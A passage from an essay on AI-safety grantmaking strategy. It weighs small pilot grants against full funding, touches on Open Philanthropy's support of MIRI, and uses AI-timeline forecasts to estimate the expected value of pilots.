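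Small grants have drawbacks that the pilot example leaves out. Reviewing a proposal well can take weeks of expert time, and the grantee has to spend time on the review too. Part of MIRI's first grant was compensation for the time it spent. A small grant can also lead to larger ones without much new evidence. Once a funder supplies a large share of an organisation's budget, ending its support may force the organisation to dismiss staff, so the funder has less freedom to turn down the next stage than it planned to have. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

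Funding early makes more sense when nobody else will test the method, the test is cheap, and its result will be clear. It also makes sense when the grant brings people into a field, which can be valuable even if their first project fails. A pilot can still be worth funding if general AI might arrive soon, though the case for it is weaker. The chance that general AI arrives within two years is 8% on the AI Impacts forecast and 21% on Metaculus'. If the payoff fell by those percentages, the good pilot in the example would still be worth 0.18 or 0.13 respectively, even if it took two years.

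Like waiting, funding a pilot first is most useful when the funder is close to indifferent about the full project. If she would support the project whatever the pilot's results, the pilot only adds cost and delay.

Funders who make these grants should expect most of them to fail. In the example, a single pilot leads to a successful project only 4% of the time. Twenty independent pilots would cost as much as one full project and lead to two or three more grants. Together they have an expected value of 4.3, but there is a 44% chance that none of them would lead to a successful project. A funder who judged this approach by her first few grants would probably abandon it too early.

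The funder could pay in 2026 for the part of the proposal on supervising advanced AI that tests the method on existing systems, and postpone the larger grant until 2028. By then she would have the test results and two more years of evidence about AI. This works only if the method's performance on existing systems helps predict its performance on far more capable ones, a point on which the two researchers in the earlier example disagreed.

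Before making the grant, the funder could write down which results would make her fund the larger project and which would make her stop, with a probability for each. If she can't name a result that would change her mind, the grant may still be worth making to train researchers or keep a team together, but she shouldn't count the evidence as one of its benefits.
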